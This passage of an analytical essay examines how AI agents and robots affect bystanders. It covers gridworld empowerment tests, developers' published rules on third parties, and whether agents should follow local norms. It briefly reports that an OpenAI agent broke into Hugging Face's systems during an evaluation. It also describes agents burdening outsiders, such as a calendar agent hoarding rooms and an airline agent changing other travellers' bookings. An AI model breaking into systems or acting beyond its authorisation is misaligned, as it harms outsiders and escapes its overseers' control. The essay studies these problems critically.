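The researchers examined some of the worst layouts. In one, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another, the assistant built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user's goal never appeared there.

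In the third case, whether the assistant counts as disempowering the bystander depends on the reference. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander, so one that ignores the corner counts as disempowering by comparison. Compared with having no assistant, the one that ignores the corner has done nothing to the bystander. Whether failing to help should count as harm is an old debate about acts and omissions, and choosing a reference settles it implicitly.

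The percentages count any drop, however small, so an assistant that made no difference on average could still show a drop in many layouts. The 96% is therefore much stronger evidence than the figures near one half. The tests used 25-square worlds with a bystander who never adapts. They show that helping one person can disempower another without anyone intending it, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen on a street.

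Yang and colleagues tried one remedy, rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. That rate is far higher than any in the table for the same objective, so these layouts probably weren't typical. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, but Yang and colleagues say that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, so the problem of choosing w remains.

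A robot that used empowerment on a pavement would also need to know what each bystander is able to do, even in a crowd. If it assumed that everyone can step off a kerb, it would calculate that the woman in the wheelchair had plenty of options while it blocked her only one. Empowerment has little to do with manners. If a robot drives between two people who are talking, they can still go anywhere they like afterwards, so their empowerment has barely changed, but they are annoyed. Preserving options looks like a useful backstop for the severe cases that nobody listed, but a robot would need learned norms as well.

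### Agents that email, book and buy

Yang and colleagues also describe a calendar assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms and popular time slots for a manager. This makes it harder for the rest of the team to arrange their own work, even if the assistant doesn't know they exist.

Agents of this kind are now ordinary products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI says it keeps important decisions in the user's hands through rules the user can set and a separate check before a dot acts, but someone who receives a dot's email cannot set these rules.

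An agent can send messages with almost no effort, so effort no longer limits how many people it bothers. Suppose an agent asks 40 plumbers for a quote to save its user £30. If each plumber spends ten minutes on a reply, they lose nearly seven hours in total, and 39 of them get nothing for it. A person would have phoned three or four, mainly to save their own time. An agent that counts only its user's time and money has no reason to contact so few.

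It also learns less from the people it bothers than a robot does. A pedestrian may shake her head at a robot, but a plumber might delete an agent's request because he is fed up with such requests or because he is on holiday, and the agent can't tell which. Some outsiders don't react at all because they don't know that anything has happened. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) imagine a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant sends it to people outside the in-house team, although it should have stayed within the team. The people whose affairs are in the brief may learn of the breach long afterwards, or never.

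Researchers and companies know that agents affect outsiders but seldom explain what those outsiders can do about it. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about AI agents to see how much a reader could learn about the controls on those agents. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they recorded whether certain features were clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent.

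| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A check before an action with consequences | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effect | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(In two rows the numbers add up to 62 because the feature didn't apply to one document.)

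Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties, but few of these explained how an affected person would be told or could object. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was a general proposal for AI that people can contest, without a working agent.

These figures cover only public documents, and Shi and DiFranzo state that companies may have controls they haven't published. They chose documents rich in technical detail, not a random sample, and one person did the coding, with no second coder to check it. A paper about how well an agent can edit software would also have little reason to discuss complaints. But the pattern was the same in the 17 documents that weren't research papers, where complaints would be less out of place. Nine of them clearly described records, and one clearly described a way to object.

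Shi and DiFranzo trace an action from the permission behind it to the remedy for it to show where the gap matters. An airline agent, for instance, may change a booking for several travellers when only one has asked. Even a complete log of its steps is useless to a traveller who has never seen the agent and doesn't know the log exists. If the ticket was non-refundable, the agent can't undo the change, and somebody has to pay compensation.

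They propose that the agent should stop for confirmation just before the step that is hard to reverse, and show exactly who and what it will affect. More frequent prompts would be worse, because people soon click through them without reading. They also argue that having access doesn't give someone authority, so being able to edit a shared calendar doesn't give someone the right to cancel a colleague's meeting. Each action should have a reference number that an outsider can quote, along with the name of whoever is responsible for correcting any mistake. They warn against recording everything for this purpose, since an outsider needs to see only the action that concerned them, and full logs expose other people's messages and files to more readers.

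But a reference number doesn't help someone who can't tell whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why software agents are harder to trace than a delivery robot with a company's name on its side. The person affected sees the messages or web traffic but not the account behind them, while the company hosting the model has records of the account but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the trouble. One example in the paper is a badly configured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another firm's service. The same problem arose on a larger scale in 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in one of its own evaluations. But nothing in the attack traffic identified OpenAI, so even a firm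 with security staff couldn't tell whose agent it was, and a plumber would have little chance of finding out.

### What developers have written about people who aren't users

Because outsiders can do little for themselves, much depends on how developers train their models to treat them. The two best-known public statements on this come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions run out. It organises the guidance around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected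 and following relevant social and professional norms, so the models should now follow social norms by default.

The revision is more mixed on side effects. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) already listed controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes, and one of its examples of a mistake is spreading inaccurate and damaging information about a person. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects an agent to fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version moves the principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can.

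There is a reasonable case for the change, since most side effects of an agent's work fall on the user's own files and money, and users are entitled to let an agent make a mess of their own folders. Mowshowitz dislikes the change but also reports the view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. However, the same principle covers other people's folders. A protection for bystanders is weak if the user can switch it off, because the user is the one who gains from doing so. OpenAI's firm safety boundaries still prevent a user from authorising serious harm, but they would hardly cover a few hours of plumbers' time. It would make more sense to let users waive only the side effects that they themselves will bear.

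Another new root-level rule should help outsiders. The model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that wrongly concludes it is in a test could email real people, assuming nobody will read the messages.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) defines principals as the people whose instructions its model Claude should act on. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, such as those in an email it reads, as information rather than orders, but should still show these people decency and care. The document also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, whose standards include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Similarly, a good estate agent works for the seller and doesn't seek a compromise between seller and buyer, but doesn't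 lie to the buyer about damp in the house.

The professional standard handles deception well. It gives less guidance on the manager's calendar, since booking a free meeting room isn't deceitful and "harm" is a strong word for it. OpenAI's language about care is broad enough to include the colleagues, but it doesn't specify how much their interests should count. A developer could follow either document and still not know whether saving the customer 20 seconds justifies delaying fifteen pedestrians by 2 seconds each.

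OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes, and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. The documents are evidence of the companies' aims, but only tests on cases involving real outsiders could show how their agents treat them.

### Whether observed norms deserve obedience

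If a developer tells an agent to follow relevant social norms, the agent will follow bad ones too unless something prevents it. Gabriel and colleagues argue that agents should be aligned with societal norms and users' well-being as well as with the intentions of users and developers. As a starting point, they suggest that an agent shouldn't do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. That rule excludes the worst practices where they are illegal, but unwritten norms matter mostly in situations the law doesn't cover.

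There are still good reasons to defer to local practice. Outsiders are bad at telling which customs matter, as the Awá hunters' arrows show. A robot that behaves as people expect is also easier to walk past. A delivery company has no particular standing to reform a neighbourhood's manners. If it programmed its own ethics into a fleet, one firm's opinions would determine how its robots behaved on pavements in every city it served, and residents who disagreed would find it harder to argue with the fleet than with a rude neighbour.

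But practice can be unfair in ways that nobody defends. If a robot learned its penalties from pedestrians' paths in the first San Diego experiment, and used the same walking cost as before, it would go about 1.5 metres further out of its way to avoid passing between two men than to avoid passing between two women.

Norms also don't always reflect what people want. The Oregon landlords were all willing to rent to unmarried couples but believed that many other landlords weren't. If a letting agency had used a software agent to screen tenants in line with local expectations, the agent could have turned these couples away on behalf of landlords willing to accept them, and each refusal would have made the supposed norm look more real. Respect for the community is a poor reason to defer to the norm in this case, because no landlord in the group held the view the agent would be enforcing.

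The data also leaves out people who avoid the place where it was collected. If wheelchair users have given up on a street because its pavements are bad, nobody there objects when something blocks a ramp. A robot that learned only from that street would conclude that ramps are an acceptable place to wait. Its estimate of local practice might be accurate, but that practice developed without the people it shuts out.

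A defender of deference can reply that some of these aren't really norms. Hardly anyone on the San Diego campus, if asked, would say that it is more acceptable to interrupt women. People there share the expectation that one doesn't walk between people who are talking, but they apply it unevenly. A robot can follow the norm evenly by using one penalty for every pair, set to match how people treat men. In that case the fix delays the customer by a few seconds and needs no moral theory. The robot also doesn't have to guess anyone's gender, as it would to copy the bias.

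This reply doesn't work for a norm that people would openly defend, such as a real agreement among landlords to refuse certain tenants. It helps to ask who bears the burden when the agent obeys. If a street has a pointless custom of passing on one side of a fountain, obeying takes a little of the operator's time, and the robot may as well go along with it. But a group's expectation isn't a sufficient reason to obey its norm if doing so burdens someone outside the group, like the couple looking for a flat, who had no part in the landlords' expectations.

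The test isn't always easy to apply. The regulars on a discussion board may expect an agent to ignore beginners' questions. That looks like simple restraint, which requires nothing of the agent, but it leaves the beginners worse off. On the other hand, the board may have stayed useful for years only because the regulars kept it selective. Someone has to judge such cases, and if the developer does it, the developer's values again shape what the agent does.

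Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, thinks that this happens with every proposal of this kind. People's values conflict, and combining them into a single objective still leaves whoever designs the combination to choose between them. Values also change over time, and AI systems can change them. An agent helps sustain a norm by obeying it and weakens it by ignoring it, so a large fleet can't avoid affecting the customs of the streets it uses.

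Großmann considers aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single right set of values, but objects that it only replaces the problem of finding the values with the problem of defining a fair process. That objection is correct, but the change would still help bystanders. A pedestrian can't inspect the weight in a reward function, and wouldn't know how to interpret 0.67 if she could. But she can find out whether anyone who uses a wheelchair had a say in setting it, and if nobody did, she can complain about that in terms that a council or a newspaper will understand.
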